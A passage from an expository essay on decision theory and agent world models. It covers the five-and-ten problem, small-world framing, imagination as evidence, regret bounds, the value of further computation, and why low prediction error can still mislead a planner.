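In their second method, the agent still searches for proofs, but in a particular order. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. Taking each outcome in turn, it goes through its policies, looking for a proof that one leads to that outcome. It adopts the first policy for which it finds such a proof.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent starts with the outcome U = 10. Suppose it first looks for a proof of "A = 5 → U = 10". If it found one, it would take the $5 and get 5, which would make the sentence false. So if its logic proves only truths, there is no such proof. It then looks for a proof of "A = 10 → U = 10", finds one in the world program and takes the $10. In the original program, by contrast, acting on the spurious sentence made it true. The order of the search serves the same purpose as the chicken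 rule, because an agent that proved that it would not adopt some policy could also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome, and would therefore adopt it.

This seems the neatest fix for the five-and-ten problem itself. It requires a halting oracle, which Soares and Fallenstein accept because they want a definition, not a working program. It also requires a proof that some policy leads to a good outcome, and there may be none if the world involves chance or if other agents are proving things about this one.

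The method can also give bad results when every proof is correct. Soares and Fallenstein take an example from Vladimir Slepnev, in which a person and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that player's number in dollars. Otherwise neither gets anything. The person remembers that the agent is a very good predictor and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, because any higher number would pay nothing. The agent would have done better against someone it could not predict.

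The method can fail more seriously when the agent evaluates a program other than itself. Suppose a program can output High, Med or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, but its code just outputs Low. It is easy to prove that this program never outputs Med, and therefore also that "if it outputs Med, the payoff is 3". The method may then select Med as the program's best choice. This time the spurious figure is too high, and nothing corrects it, because the program outputs Low regardless of what is proved about it. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would also count as an agent.

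### Treating oneself as someone else

Later contributors to the forums where much of this is discussed have suggested that the agent reason about a substitute. In one version, the agent imagines a copy of itself with the same program, except that its choice is already fixed at 10, and asks what payoff this copy would get. The copy doesn't search for proofs about its own choice, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply, and the answer is 10. This is close to McCarthy's test with the cut output wire.

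Replacing the agent with a copy whose choice is fixed works for the two bills, but it assumes that the agent can find itself in the world and put the copy in its place. The substitution can also go wrong when others read the agent's program. Suppose a partner cooperates only with agents that would change their behaviour in response to the partner's. The copy would not, so the agent predicts that the partner will refuse to cooperate whichever choice the copy is given. The agent then refuses too, although the partner might have cooperated with the original. The person who proposed the substitution accepts this drawback and also assumes that others treat a fixed choice and a deliberate one alike.

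A more recent suggestion is that the agent should model itself as if it were another agent. People seem to do something like this when they set an alarm clock, estimating how sleepy they will be tomorrow much as they would for a friend. An agent that has to predict others must already be able to model them, so it might use the same ability to simulate its own untaken acts. But the suggestion's proponent concedes that this only replaces one problem with another, because nobody has explained what it means to treat something as external. The program that always outputs Low also suggests that treating an agent as external is not enough. An observer who knows another agent's program completely can prove what it will not do, and can then derive anything about what would happen if it did.

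### Does any real agent have this problem?

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* questions whether the example is about choice at all, focusing on a version of the program that acts only when it proves one particular sentence. It argues that this program isn't designed to get as much money as it can, only to look for a proof of an arbitrary statement and take the $5 if it finds one. The objection is fair for that version and partly fair for Demski and Garrabrant's first program, but not for the program that takes whichever bill has the higher figure in the first proof it finds. That program has no built-in preference for the $5, yet it can still go wrong in a complicated enough world.

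A more serious objection is that Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, whereas every real agent has to stop searching eventually. If the limit is a million characters and the shortest proof of P is longer than that, the agent will not find it. The first step of the derivation then fails and the agent takes the $10. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* remarks that the agent in the example might check whether each of the first 10^(10^100) numbers encodes a proof, which no physical computer could do.

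*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) answers part of this objection by proving a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited memory and speed. Limiting the proof search therefore rules out self-fulfilling proofs only if the limit is low enough, and an agent with so low a limit may also miss the correct proofs in a complicated world.

Critch uses the theorem to show how such proofs can help. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Critch's agents can reach mutual cooperation by writing proofs about themselves and each other. So a ban on every proof that helps to make itself true would also rule out some useful proofs.

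A sceptic can object that nobody builds planners that search for proofs about their own text, and Demski and Garrabrant agree that they are not predicting such failures in future machines. They use the example because it is simple. The agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger bill, yet a natural way of writing down its reasoning still goes wrong. Garrabrant's market suggests that the fault is not limited to formal proof, although his example depends on a dishonest trader that starts with most of the money. One of his readers defends this as worst-case analysis, which is often all that is possible because the markets are hard to analyse precisely.

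So the sceptic seems right that no existing agent is likely to lose $5 in exactly this way. That does not show the problem is solved, because existing agents mostly avoid it by leaving themselves out of their models, as the chess program does. This works as long as the world responds only to what the agent does. But the interviewer who reads the would-be guard's program also responds to how the agent decides, so an agent that leaves its decision procedure out of its model cannot predict what the interviewer will do.

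## Why is a model's verdict evidence about the actual payoff?

Even if an agent can safely leave itself out of its model, it isn't obvious why the agent should believe the model's figures. When the traveller works out how long the back road takes, she adds up numbers she already has, without going to look at the road. Because the calculation includes no new observation, it may seem that she can't know any more about the road afterwards than she did before.

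### Learning without looking

In a discussion on The Brains Blog, the philosopher Bence Nanay describes a shopper choosing between one large packet of cookies and two small ones. The large packet holds 56 cookies and costs 9.99. The small ones hold 27 each and cost 4.99 each. The shopper has read all the labels, but she still has to work out that two small packets give her 54 cookies for 9.98, so the large packet has two more cookies and costs only 0.01 more. The labels implied this, but she didn't know it until she did the sum.

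An agent can likewise use a model to work out what its information implies. An ideal reasoner would see every implication immediately and learn nothing from a calculation. Standard probability theory describes such a reasoner, since it requires credence 1 in every logical truth, however hard it is to prove. Real agents need a theory in which thinking can change a credence. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of the logical inductor, whose prices for mathematical statements can change before anyone has proved or refuted the statements.

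The same goes for reasoning from a supposition, such as that you take the back road. *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* (Stich and Nichols, 1997) quotes the philosopher Jane Heal, who notes that someone who merely supposes q and r can see that p would follow.

The shopper's conclusion is only as good as the information she starts from. If the number printed on the packet is wrong, her multiplication will give a wrong answer, and nothing in the calculation will reveal the error. Repeating the calculation protects her only against arithmetic mistakes.

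### The wind tunnel

Heal compares simulation to testing a model aircraft in a wind tunnel. Engineers vary the model's shape and the wind speed, and use their measurements to predict how a full-sized aircraft will fly. They need a reason to think that the model and the aircraft will behave alike, "at least in a usefully wide range of circumstances". Heal was explaining how people use their own minds to predict the thoughts of others, but the same condition applies to predicting payoffs. The model must share the features of the world that the payoff depends on, just as a model aircraft in a wind tunnel needs the right wings but doesn't need seats.

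Suppose the traveller has no idea which road is faster this morning, so her credence is 0.5 for each. Her model picks the faster road 80% of the time, whichever road that is. If it picks the motorway, her credence that the motorway is faster should rise to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If the model were right only half the time, her credence should stay at 0.5. The calculation is evidence about the roads only because of the connection between the model and the roads. She can't establish that connection by running the model again, so she needs other grounds for it, such as a record of past journeys. Engineers can compare earlier tests with earlier flights, and they also have a theory of how air moves.

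The model need not be accurate about everything, and sometimes it should make the same mistake as the thing it models. Stich and Nichols discuss the Ames room, a room built so that a dog in one corner can look much larger than a man in another. A person can predict how the room will look to someone else by looking through the viewing window. The person's impression of the dog's size is wrong, but it is excellent evidence of the other person's impression, because both people's eyes and brains make the same error.

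### Small worlds

Every model leaves something out. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage contrasted the proverbs "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Someone who took the first literally would have to plan her whole life in advance, with provision for everything that might happen, which Savage thought was far beyond anyone's powers. People have to leave some decisions until later, so they frame each decision with only a few distinctions. Savage called such a frame a small world. The traveller's small world distinguishes a clear motorway from a jammed one, but not a jam of red cars from a jam of blue ones.

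An outcome in a small world is therefore a group of more detailed outcomes. "Arrive after 70 minutes" covers mornings when nobody notices and mornings when she misses a meeting. The group's payoff should be the average of its members' payoffs, weighted by how likely each member is if she takes the option in question. A more detailed framing leaves the ranking of the options unchanged if all these averages are right, but may reverse it if some are wrong.

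*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) gives an example based on a well-known, perhaps legendary, story from colonial India. A Governor offers a bounty for dead cobras. People hunt cobras but also breed them for the money, and many of the bred snakes escape. In the example, the snake population can be 0, 1 or 2. Each unit of snakes lowers the Governor's payoff by 2, and paying the bounty lowers it by 1. Without a bounty, the population is 1. The Governor expects the bounty to reduce it to 0, but breeding raises it to 2.

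| | Bounty | No bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Governor's model | −1 | −2 |
| Actual payoff | −5 | −2 |

The Governor's model has a single outcome for "bounty", and he gives it the payoff it would have if nobody bred snakes. Suppose he had considered breeding and given it credence b. The value of the bounty would then have been

(1 − b) × (−1) + b × (−5) = −1 − 4b

which is better than −2 only if b is below 0.25. He effectively used b = 0 because breeding had not occurred to him.

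This is worrying because he could have checked that his framing was safe only by considering a finer one, which would also be a small world. If he added breeding to his model, he might still leave out a police force that would stop the breeding, and the bounty would look good again. Savage had no rule for choosing small worlds and thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience. However, an omitted distinction can reverse a ranking only if it affects some options differently from others, so the traveller should look for things that would delay her on one road and not the other. This doesn't help with distinctions she never thinks of.

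McCarthy's point that the situations an agent computes are only approximate leads to the same conclusion. In greedy John's model, situation S1 contains $2 million but not the tax on it or the weather that day. McCarthy and Hayes had already remarked in 1969 that the universe is too large for anyone to describe a situation completely. Many complete states of the world would fit John's S1, and he will get the payoff of just one of them. His computed payoff can still be useful, just as a map that omits trees can give the right distances.

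### Imagined scenes

People can imagine whatever they like, which is an obvious reason to distrust a model that is an imagined scene. The philosopher Timothy Williamson answers with the example of a walker who comes to a stream across her path. She chooses to imagine jumping, but she doesn't have to choose where she lands. If she lets the scene develop by itself, she may find that she reaches the far bank or, if the stream is wider, that she falls short. Her view of the stream and her long experience of jumping guide the scene.

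The philosopher Amy Kind thinks that imagination can justify beliefs about the world if the imaginer keeps the world as it is except for the change she is considering, and follows that change through to its consequences. One of Kind's examples is Temple Grandin, who designs livestock equipment and can test a design by picturing it at work. Grandin used this ability to design a better vat of liquid for ridding cattle of parasites, because cattle often panicked when farmers drove them into the old ones. In *The Compatibilist Imagination*, an interview with 3:16 AM, Kind describes imagination as a skill that people can improve with practice.

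Imagining a scene can teach someone something new, even though the constraints on the scene come from what she already knows. The shopper already knew what the cookie labels said, and she still learned something from them. The walker may have no opinion about how far she can jump until she imagines the scene and uses her experience to form one.

Nanay accepts that imagination can be reliable, but thinks it is unreliable in the decisions that matter most. In *The Role of Imagination in Decision-Making*, he proposes that a person choosing between two acts imagines herself in each outcome and compares the two scenes, rather than comparing how likely each act is to satisfy her desires, given her beliefs, as on the usual view. Suppose she has to choose between a job at a prestigious university in a dull town and a job at a weaker university in a great city. She knows some facts about both places,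 but she has to make up what her house and her Saturday nights would be like, and what sort of person she will be by then. Nanay considers this guesswork unreliable, so he doubts that such comparisons will regularly pick the better job.

His evidence is that irrelevant things influence people's choices. People choose differently when the same sums of money are described as losses rather than gains, and in one experiment they judged other people differently after holding a hot drink. Imagination is also easy to influence. In a 1972 experiment, people who tried to picture the New York skyline while unknowingly looking at a faint image of a tomato pictured the city at sunset. If people choose by imagining, stray influences should affect their choices too. This argument is suggestive, but it is hard to test because the explanation would fit almost any stray influence. The hot drink experiment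 is also weak evidence, because later researchers failed to reproduce the effect.

Critics on The Brains Blog questioned how many decisions work this way. One gave the example of someone at a conference who wants coffee ten minutes before the next session, when the nearest café is five minutes away. Simple arithmetic seems enough to decide. Nanay replied that he would picture himself in the queue and then trying not to spill the coffee, but he agreed that some decisions involve no imagining, and gave the cookies as his own example. His theory could cover more decisions if people often imagined things unconsciously. In *Can imagination be unconscious?*, Kind considers four arguments for unconscious imagining and finds none successful.

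Williamson and Nanay disagree less than they seem to, because the people in their examples have different amounts of relevant experience. The walker has jumped over things hundreds of times and seen where she landed, while the academic has perhaps moved to a new city twice. The academic may imagine her move as vividly as the walker imagines her jump, but she has much less reason to think it will go as she imagines.

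### What good choices reveal about a model

A record of good choices may not be evidence of a good model, because a system can build one without any model. A thermostat, for example, can keep a room warm for years without a model of the room, but its success depends on being connected to a heater. Levine imagines wiring one to an air conditioner instead. Whenever the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder.

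Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that keeps choosing well when its environment changes. The changes are interventions like Pearl's. The agent is told what has changed but gets no chance to practise before it chooses. Their causal models specify which things in the environment influence which others, and with what probabilities.

Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent has low regret after every intervention in a large class, then its choices alone are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences its payoff. The lower the regret, the better the approximation, and with no regret the model is exact. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can use it to choose with low regret.

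Levine explains the proof with a choice between two treatments. Suppose treatment B cures 50% of patients with any infection, while treatment A cures 80% of bacterial infections and 20% of viral ones. A doctor can't tell which infection a patient has, but she knows that a proportion α of her patients have the bacterial kind. Treatment A then cures a proportion

0.8α + 0.2(1 − α) = 0.2 + 0.6α

of them, so she should switch from B to A when α passes 0.5. If she wrongly believes that A cures every bacterial infection, she will switch at 0.375. On a ward where α is 0.4, she will use A and cure 44% of her patients when she could have cured 50%. To avoid such losses on every possible ward, she has to switch close to 0.5. Someone who watches where she switches can therefore work backwards to what her choices imply about the treatments. Each switching point gives one equation, and with enough interventions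 there are enough equations to recover the whole model.

The claim that an agent with low regret must carry a causal model does not imply that the agent runs simulations. Levine points out that the theorem leaves open how the agent represents the model, or whether it does so at all. A table listing the right treatment for every α would contain the same information, much as the tic-tac-toe table contains the results of somebody's earlier look-ahead.

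The theorem also requires success under a very wide range of changes, and it applies only when the agent's act does not alter the things that determine its payoff. The traveller more or less meets this second condition, because her one car hardly affects the traffic, but the Governor fails it because his bounty changes what people do. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to series of decisions in which acts do have such effects. Richens and Everitt, with David Abel, also proved a companion theorem about agents that achieve many different multi-step goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends that theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) derives similar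 conclusions from low regret on average, a weaker requirement than low regret in every case.

An agent can do well at most of its tasks, though, even if its model is badly wrong about things that don't affect those tasks. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of web tasks, where success often depends on one or two steps such as logging in. The paper's theorem guarantees that the model is accurate only for the particular steps at which the agent has proved competent. If the traveller arrives on time through snow, roadworks and school holidays, her model of the roads she uses is probably about right, but her record is much weaker evidence about her model of the roads she never takes.

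### The option nobody tries

The traveller gets feedback only about the road she takes. Halpern and colleagues study how such selective feedback affects an agent's beliefs about cause and effect. In their story, the Aition tribe gets up before dawn every day to perform a ritual, because they believe that otherwise their god would not let the sun rise. Their model gives the ritual a payoff of 9 and skipping it a payoff of 0. They have never skipped it, and the sun has come up every morning, as they predicted.

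The tribe is in what Halpern and colleagues call a steady state. Its act is the best one according to its beliefs, and the result gives it no reason to change them. Its disappointment is zero every morning, but its regret is positive if the ritual takes any effort. The Governor was luckier in that he overrated the bounty, so he tried it, saw more snakes and found out that he was wrong. If he had underrated it, he would not have tried it and would not have discovered his mistake.

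In a world without chance, Halpern and colleagues show, an agent that is able to arrive at the true model will eventually reach a steady state, though it may still hold false beliefs there. With chance involved, it may never settle at all. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and each pays off half the time. The agent considers only two theories. On one of them right pays off 75% of the time and left 50%, and on the other these figures are reversed. If the agent believes that right is better, it goes right and succeeds half the time, which is what the other theory predicts for going right. Eventually it changes its mind and goes left, where the same thing happens. It will go on switching forever, because each option refutes the theory that recommends it. (This costs the agent nothing here, since the two options are equally good.)

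Exploration would free the tribe from its ritual, as it helped the agent with the two bills. The agents in this work can value what they would learn from an act, but the tribe is certain of its theory, so it sees nothing to learn from skipping the ritual. Halpern and colleagues therefore describe an agent that suspects its theory may be incomplete. It gives each act some chance of an unforeseen surprise and puts a value on being surprised. But this changes the agent's choice only when the familiar options are poor, so a tribe that is satisfied with its mornings has little reason to experiment.

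Further thought can sometimes replace a trial. If the traveller underrates the back road because she added up the distances wrongly, she can correct her figure by redoing the sum, but thinking won't correct an error that comes from not knowing about the new bypass.

### When another run is worth its cost

Suppose one option stands at 10 and another at 9. A further run of the model would move the second option to 13 or 5, with equal chance. Without the run, the agent takes the first option and expects 10. With the run, it takes the second option if that moves to 13, and otherwise stays with the first, so it expects

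0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 10 = 11.5

The run raises the expected payoff by 1.5, so the agent should do it if the resources it uses are worth less than that. The two possible estimates after the run, 13 and 5, should average to 9, the estimate before the run, because an agent that expected its estimate to rise should have raised it already.

The run is valuable because it might change the choice. If it could move the estimate for the second option only to 9.5 or 8.5, the agent would take the first option whatever the result, so the run would have no value. For the same reason, a long calculation about two nearly equal options can be a waste of time if it will only reveal which is slightly better.

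These figures also assume that the new estimates are evidence about the actual payoffs. Suppose the run's result is unrelated to the actual payoffs, so that the second option's expected payoff stays at 9 whatever the result. An agent that trusts the run will switch to the second option half the time and get an average of 9 instead of 10 when it does. Its overall average is 9.5, so trusting the run lowers its expected payoff by 0.5, even if the computing uses no resources.

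Bolton and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Thinking Ahead*, work out when to stop thinking in a more realistic case. An investor knows that she will later choose between a safe act and a risky one, and that the details will depend on how things turn out. In each period she can think about one of these future choices, and may discover what the risky act would pay. Thinking takes only time, but she prefers to have her money sooner. If she thinks before she invests, she can react faster later, but she delays the investment.

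The best policy depends on how many future choices there are. With very few, she should think through all of them before she invests. With more, she should start with the most important, invest if what she finds is good enough, and otherwise keep thinking. With a great many, she should invest immediately and think about each problem when it comes up. The middle policy resembles what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means settling for a good enough option. Simon's critics complained that he simply stipulated what counts as good enough, whereas in this model the threshold follows from the benefits and drawbacks of further thought.

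A well-known objection to any such calculation is that working out whether a run is worth doing also takes time, so the agent should first work out whether *that* calculation is worth doing, and so on without end. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud suggest that the agent should act on its best guess when a problem is overwhelming. This stops the regress, but it doesn't explain how the agent knows that a problem is overwhelming. Their investor is also given her policy without having to work it out, although finding it is harder than her original decision.

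A better reply is that the agent can follow a rule for when to stop, such as "stop when the last few runs haven't changed the ranking", instead of calculating it. It may have learned the rule from experience or been given it by its designer. The regress does show that an agent can't base every decision to think on an earlier calculation. But the agent can still have good habits of thinking, and someone else can test how well they work.

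### Which options to simulate

In *On the instrumental value of hypothetical and counterfactual thought*, Icard, Cushman and Knobe ran such a test by computer. They started from the observation that people mostly imagine good alternatives. If someone starts a quarrel with an insult, we think of the tactful thing he could have said, but we don't usually think of insults when someone is tactful. Icard and colleagues wanted to know whether this habit leads to better decisions.

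They compared five simulated agents, each with between 10 and 100 possible actions. Every action had its own probability of success, which the agent had to estimate. The agents had up to 80 trials in which to learn. In four out of five trials they simulated an action, and in the fifth they actually chose one. They differed only in how they picked the actions to simulate:

| Agent | What it simulates |
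|---|---|
| Softmax | mostly actions it already rates highly |
| Softmin | mostly actions it rates poorly |
| Infomax | the action from which it expects to learn most |
| UCB | actions with a high rating, plus a bonus for those it has examined least |
| Random | any action, with equal probability |

When success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, Softmax did better than Random, and UCB did far better than Infomax, which did slightly worse than Random. Infomax gained more information, but much of it was about actions that no sensible agent would choose. An agent needs to tell the best action from the second best, but loses little if it confuses the two worst. UCB did best in almost every environment.

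The exception was an environment where nearly all of the 25 actions were bad and a few were very good. Softmax tended to find one fairly good action and keep simulating it, so it missed a better one. This is the tribe's mistake made in simulation, since an agent that simulates only the actions it already rates highly may never correct a low estimate. Infomax worked through all the actions and eventually found the best. With 100 actions, it lost this advantage because it didn't have time to work through them all.

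Each simulated trial in these experiments succeeded with the action's true probability, so Icard and colleagues in effect gave their agents a perfect model but limited how many times the agents could consult it. The results therefore support the habit of imagining good options, but only for people whose imagination is roughly right about the options they consider.

The benefit also depends on how many actions the agent can consider when it chooses. Icard and colleagues let the agents bring several actions to mind, find out how good each one was in the circumstances, and take the best. When the agents could consider four of the 25 actions, having simulated the good ones beforehand still helped. When they could consider about ten, the differences between the agents disappeared, except where good actions were very rare. In that case, Infomax kept its advantage even when the agents could consider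 20 actions.

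## How accurate must a model be to pick the right option?

The agents in Icard and colleagues' experiments had a perfect model. A real agent's model is always somewhat wrong, and whether this leads to a bad choice depends on whether the errors change the order of the options. Suppose the traveller's model gives 40 minutes for the motorway and 50 for the back road, as before, and consider two ways the roads might really be:

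| | Motorway | Back road | Mean squared error | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her model's figure | 40 | 50 | | motorway |
| True averages, first case | 70 | 80 | 900 | right |
| True averages, second case | 46 | 44 | 36 | wrong |

In the first case, her estimates for both roads are off by 30 minutes, but she still picks the faster one. In the second, they are off by only 6 minutes, and she picks the slower one. By the usual measure of inaccuracy, the average squared error, her model is 25 times worse in the first case, even though she chooses correctly there.

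### The 2ε bound

Small errors limit how much payoff an agent can lose by choosing the wrong option. Suppose every option's simulated payoff S is within ε of its expected payoff E, and let c be the option the agent chooses and b the best one.

1. The model underrates b by at most ε, so E(b) ≤ S(b) + ε.
2. The model overrates c by at most ε, so E(c) ≥ S(c) − ε.
3. The regret is E(b) − E(c), so it is at most 2ε − (S(c) − S(b)).

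The bracket is c's simulated score minus b's. It is never negative, because the agent chose the option with the highest simulated score, so the regret is at most 2ε. If the bracket is larger than 2ε, b cannot be better than c. The agent doesn't know which option is b, but it can use the gap between its highest and second-highest simulated scores instead, because every other option scores at least that far below c.

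The gap between the traveller's two estimates is 10 minutes. If her errors are at most 4 minutes, the motorway takes at most 44 minutes on average and the back road at least 46, so she is right to take the motorway. If her errors can reach 30 minutes, the motorway might average 70 minutes and the back road 20, and her regret would be 2 × 30 − 10 = 50 minutes. Errors of 6 minutes are just too large to guarantee the right choice, and in the second case in the table her regret is 2 minutes, the most the bound allows. She can still choose correctly with errors of that size, as she did when the true averages were 46 and 50 and her estimate for the motorway was 6 minutes too low.

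Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, show that the factor of two is necessary. In their example, with numbers filled in, two options are worth 20 and 0, and the model values both at 10. An agent that breaks the tie by choosing the worse option has a regret of 20, twice the model's error on each option.

The bound also assumes that the agent takes the option with the highest score. If it has too many options to score and settles for one whose score is within δ of the highest, its regret may be up to δ larger. An agent that chooses by an unusual rule can lose far more. Zhu and colleagues describe one with three options, worth 0, 0 and, say, 100. It takes the second option if the model scores the first above zero, and otherwise takes the third. If the model overrates the first option by a millionth, the agent takes the second and gets 0 instead of 100.

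### Errors over a sequence of acts

When an agent plans many steps ahead, a small error at each step may add up to a large error in the predicted total payoff. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn to act from rewards, call a bound on this error a simulation lemma. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and the lemma compares a policy's payoff in the model with its payoff in the world.

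An agent usually gives less weight to later payoffs. It multiplies a payoff t steps ahead by γ to the power t, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Let ε₁ be the most by which the model can be wrong about the payoff of a single step, and ε₂ the most by which it can be wrong about the probability of anything that might happen next. If the payoff of each step is between 0 and R, in the model as well as in the world, the version that Zhu and colleagues prove is

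|simulated total − expected total| ≤ ε₁/(1 − γ) + γRε₂/(1 − γ)²

To see where this comes from, let D be the largest error the model can make about the total from any situation. D has three sources. The first is today's payoff, which is wrong by at most ε₁. The second is that the model may put a probability of up to ε₂ in the wrong place when it predicts tomorrow's situation, and this can affect everything that follows, which is worth at most R/(1 − γ). The third is the error about the total from tomorrow onwards, which is again at most D. After discounting,

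D ≤ ε₁ + γRε₂/(1 − γ) + γD

and solving for D gives the bound. The factor 1 − γ is squared in the second term because the model can misplace probability at every step, and each such mistake can affect all the later payoffs.

Suppose a farmer has a well that yields 1 unit of water a year and will never run dry. His model's only error is to give the well a 1% chance each year of drying up for good, so ε₁ is 0 and ε₂ is 0.01. The model's discounted total is then 1/(1 − 0.99γ).

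| Discount factor | True total | Model's total | Error | Most the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.17 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.25 | 49.75 | 99 |

An error of only one percentage point about any single year has little effect on how an impatient farmer values his well, but it makes a patient one undervalue his by half. The patient farmer thinks a well worth 100 is worth 50, so he will sell it if a neighbour offers 60, and his regret will be 40.

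An agent can shorten its simulations and observe the world again after a few steps, but it then needs an estimate of the payoff from everything after the last simulated step. Zhu and colleagues show that the bound must also include any error in this estimate.

### Tiny errors and total ones

*Dual-Frontier* gives two examples to show that a model's accuracy does not determine the quality of the choices based on it. In the first, one option wins a prize half the time, both in the model and in the world. Another wins it slightly less often, say 49% of the time, but the model predicts 51%. The model's error is two percentage points, and it ranks the wrong option first. It would still do so if the error were made smaller by moving both figures equally closer to 50%.

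The reversed ranking does little harm here. The agent loses one percentage point of winning chance, and the loss shrinks with the error, as the 2ε bound requires. A reversed ranking is serious only if the options differ by a lot, and a small error can cause such a reversal only when its effects build up, as they did for the farmer.

In the second construction, an outcome has two features, and only the first affects the payoff. The model gives the right chances for the first feature, 25% with one option and 75% with the other, but is always wrong about the second. It therefore never predicts the complete outcome correctly, so ε₂ is 1, its maximum, even though the model's payoff estimates for both options are exactly right. Similarly, the traveller's model could get the colour of every car on the motorway wrong and still give the right journey time. The simulation lemma would be useless to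 her, because it counts every error, including those about things she could have left out of her small world.

An agent may be able to rely on a model for one comparison but not another. Suppose one option succeeds 25% of the time, a second somewhere between 24% and 26%, and a third 75%. The agent can use the model to choose the third option over the first, but not to tell whether the second is better than the first.

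Zhu and colleagues turn this into a rule. The agent departs from its default only if the predicted advantage is larger than a bound on the model's error plus an allowance for the limited number of model runs. If a promising alternative fails this test, the agent gathers more evidence about it. Zhu and colleagues also prove that the number of real trials needed grows with the inverse square of the advantage, so confirming an advantage half as large takes about four times as many trials. This is another reason not to spend long on nearly equal options.

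The rule was tested in 240 small simulated worlds, each with 16 states and four actions, using models learned from samples. An agent that accepted every change its model scored as an improvement made a harmful change in 5.10% of 11,520 cases, compared with 0.30% for an agent that followed the rule. Under the strictest version of the rule, an agent may refuse every change when there is little evidence.

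A second test is harder to rely on. A language model chose calls to software tools, and another model proposed revisions and predicted their effects. On average over three benchmarks, the first model succeeded on 63.46% of requests without revisions, 50.81% when it accepted every revision, and 91.62% when it followed the rule. Zhu and colleagues also report that a simpler rule accepted 99.28% of the revisions and succeeded on 68.70% of requests. If the same revisions were available in both cases, as the paper states, accepting 99.28% of them could not give a success rate 18 points higher than accepting all of them.

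The paper also describes a case in which an agent can't tell from a bad result whether its model was to blame. The agent has three possible acts but only ever considers the first two. The third always yields 100. The model predicts zero for each of the first two, so the agent takes the first by default and gets nothing. If the second act would have yielded 100, a correct model would have led the agent to choose it. If the second act would also have yielded nothing, a correct model would have made no difference, and the fault lies in the agent's failure to consider the third. The agent's record is the same in both cases, however long it is, so the agent can tell them apart only by trying the second act.

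### Which part of the error changes the choice?

The traveller's errors were the same for both roads in the first case of the opening table and opposite in the second. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates these two kinds of error in planners that work from camera images. Such a planner turns an image into a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. It predicts where each of many action sequences would move the point, and picks the sequence whose predicted end is closest to the goal.

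Min and colleagues repeatedly started a simulator from the same state, ran different sequences of actions, and compared the real end points with the predicted ones. The mean squared error is exactly the sum of two parts. The first, which they call the centre, is the squared error in the average of the predictions. The second, which they call the response, is the mean squared error in how each prediction differs from that average. For the traveller, the sum is 900 + 0 in the first case and 0 + 36 in the second.

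An error in the centre does not harm the traveller because it adds the same number of minutes to both roads. But it can harm a planner that measures distance to a goal. Suppose the goal is at 0 on a line and two sequences really end at 1 and 2, so the first is better. If the model puts both ends 3 units too low, it predicts −2 and −1, and the second looks closer to the goal. If the model instead moved both ends the same distance at right angles to the line, the order would stay the same. So the size of the shared error does not determine its effect, and only an experiment can show which part matters more.

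The main experiment used four model families and four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, moving between two rooms, steering a jointed arm and moving a cube. Each task had 256 starting states, and each state had 300 candidate sequences. Min and colleagues replaced either the centre or the response with its true value, kept the model's prediction for the other, and checked how well the resulting scores ranked the candidates.

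The centre was the larger part of the error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, repairing the response gave a better ranking and a better top 30 than repairing the centre, even though it left more error. With the PreJEPA model on the arm task, for example, the correlation between the predicted and true rankings was 0.29 higher after repairing the response. The other ten combinations were inconclusive on at least one of the three comparisons, and neither the ranking nor the top 30 clearly favoured repairing the centre in any of them. However, a separate study of a fifth model, LeWorldModel, favoured repairing the centre on two tasks.

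The experiment shows that the larger error is not always the one that leads to a bad choice. It is weaker evidence that an engineer should work on the response first, because the response repair used much more information than the centre repair. The response repair used the true differences between all 300 results, while the centre repair used only their average. An agent could not make either repair before acting, since both require the true results. All the candidates also came from LeWorldModel's planner, and the other models might have proposed different ones.

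Training a model to predict better did not reliably make it rank better either. Over ten rounds of training on the two-room task, LeWorldModel's prediction error fell by 68% with no clear improvement in its ranking. On the block task, the error fell by 82%, and the correlation with the true ranking rose only from 0.06 to 0.19. (There was one training run for each task, so this may not be typical.)

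This is partly because predicting a small difference between options keeps squared error low when it is unclear which option is better. A traveller might suspect that one road is ten minutes faster but not know which. Estimating 45 minutes for both keeps her squared error low but doesn't help her choose. When Min and colleagues trained a model further on squared error in the block task, the differences it predicted 20 steps ahead shrank from 71% of their true size to 25%, and their direction did not clearly become more accurate.

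Removing the part of LeWorldModel's training that keeps its representations of different scenes apart reduced its prediction error by a factor of about ten thousand, because the representations became nearly identical and therefore easy to predict. But its success at planning fell on every task.

Min and colleagues also tried to train better responses directly. Some of their 72 training runs improved the predicted differences, but they could not confirm that this made the planners succeed more often. On the cube task, even perfect prediction would not have been enough, because the planner scored outcomes poorly. When they gave it the real end points, its scores still had almost no correlation with how far the cube was from its target.

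### When experience is one-sided

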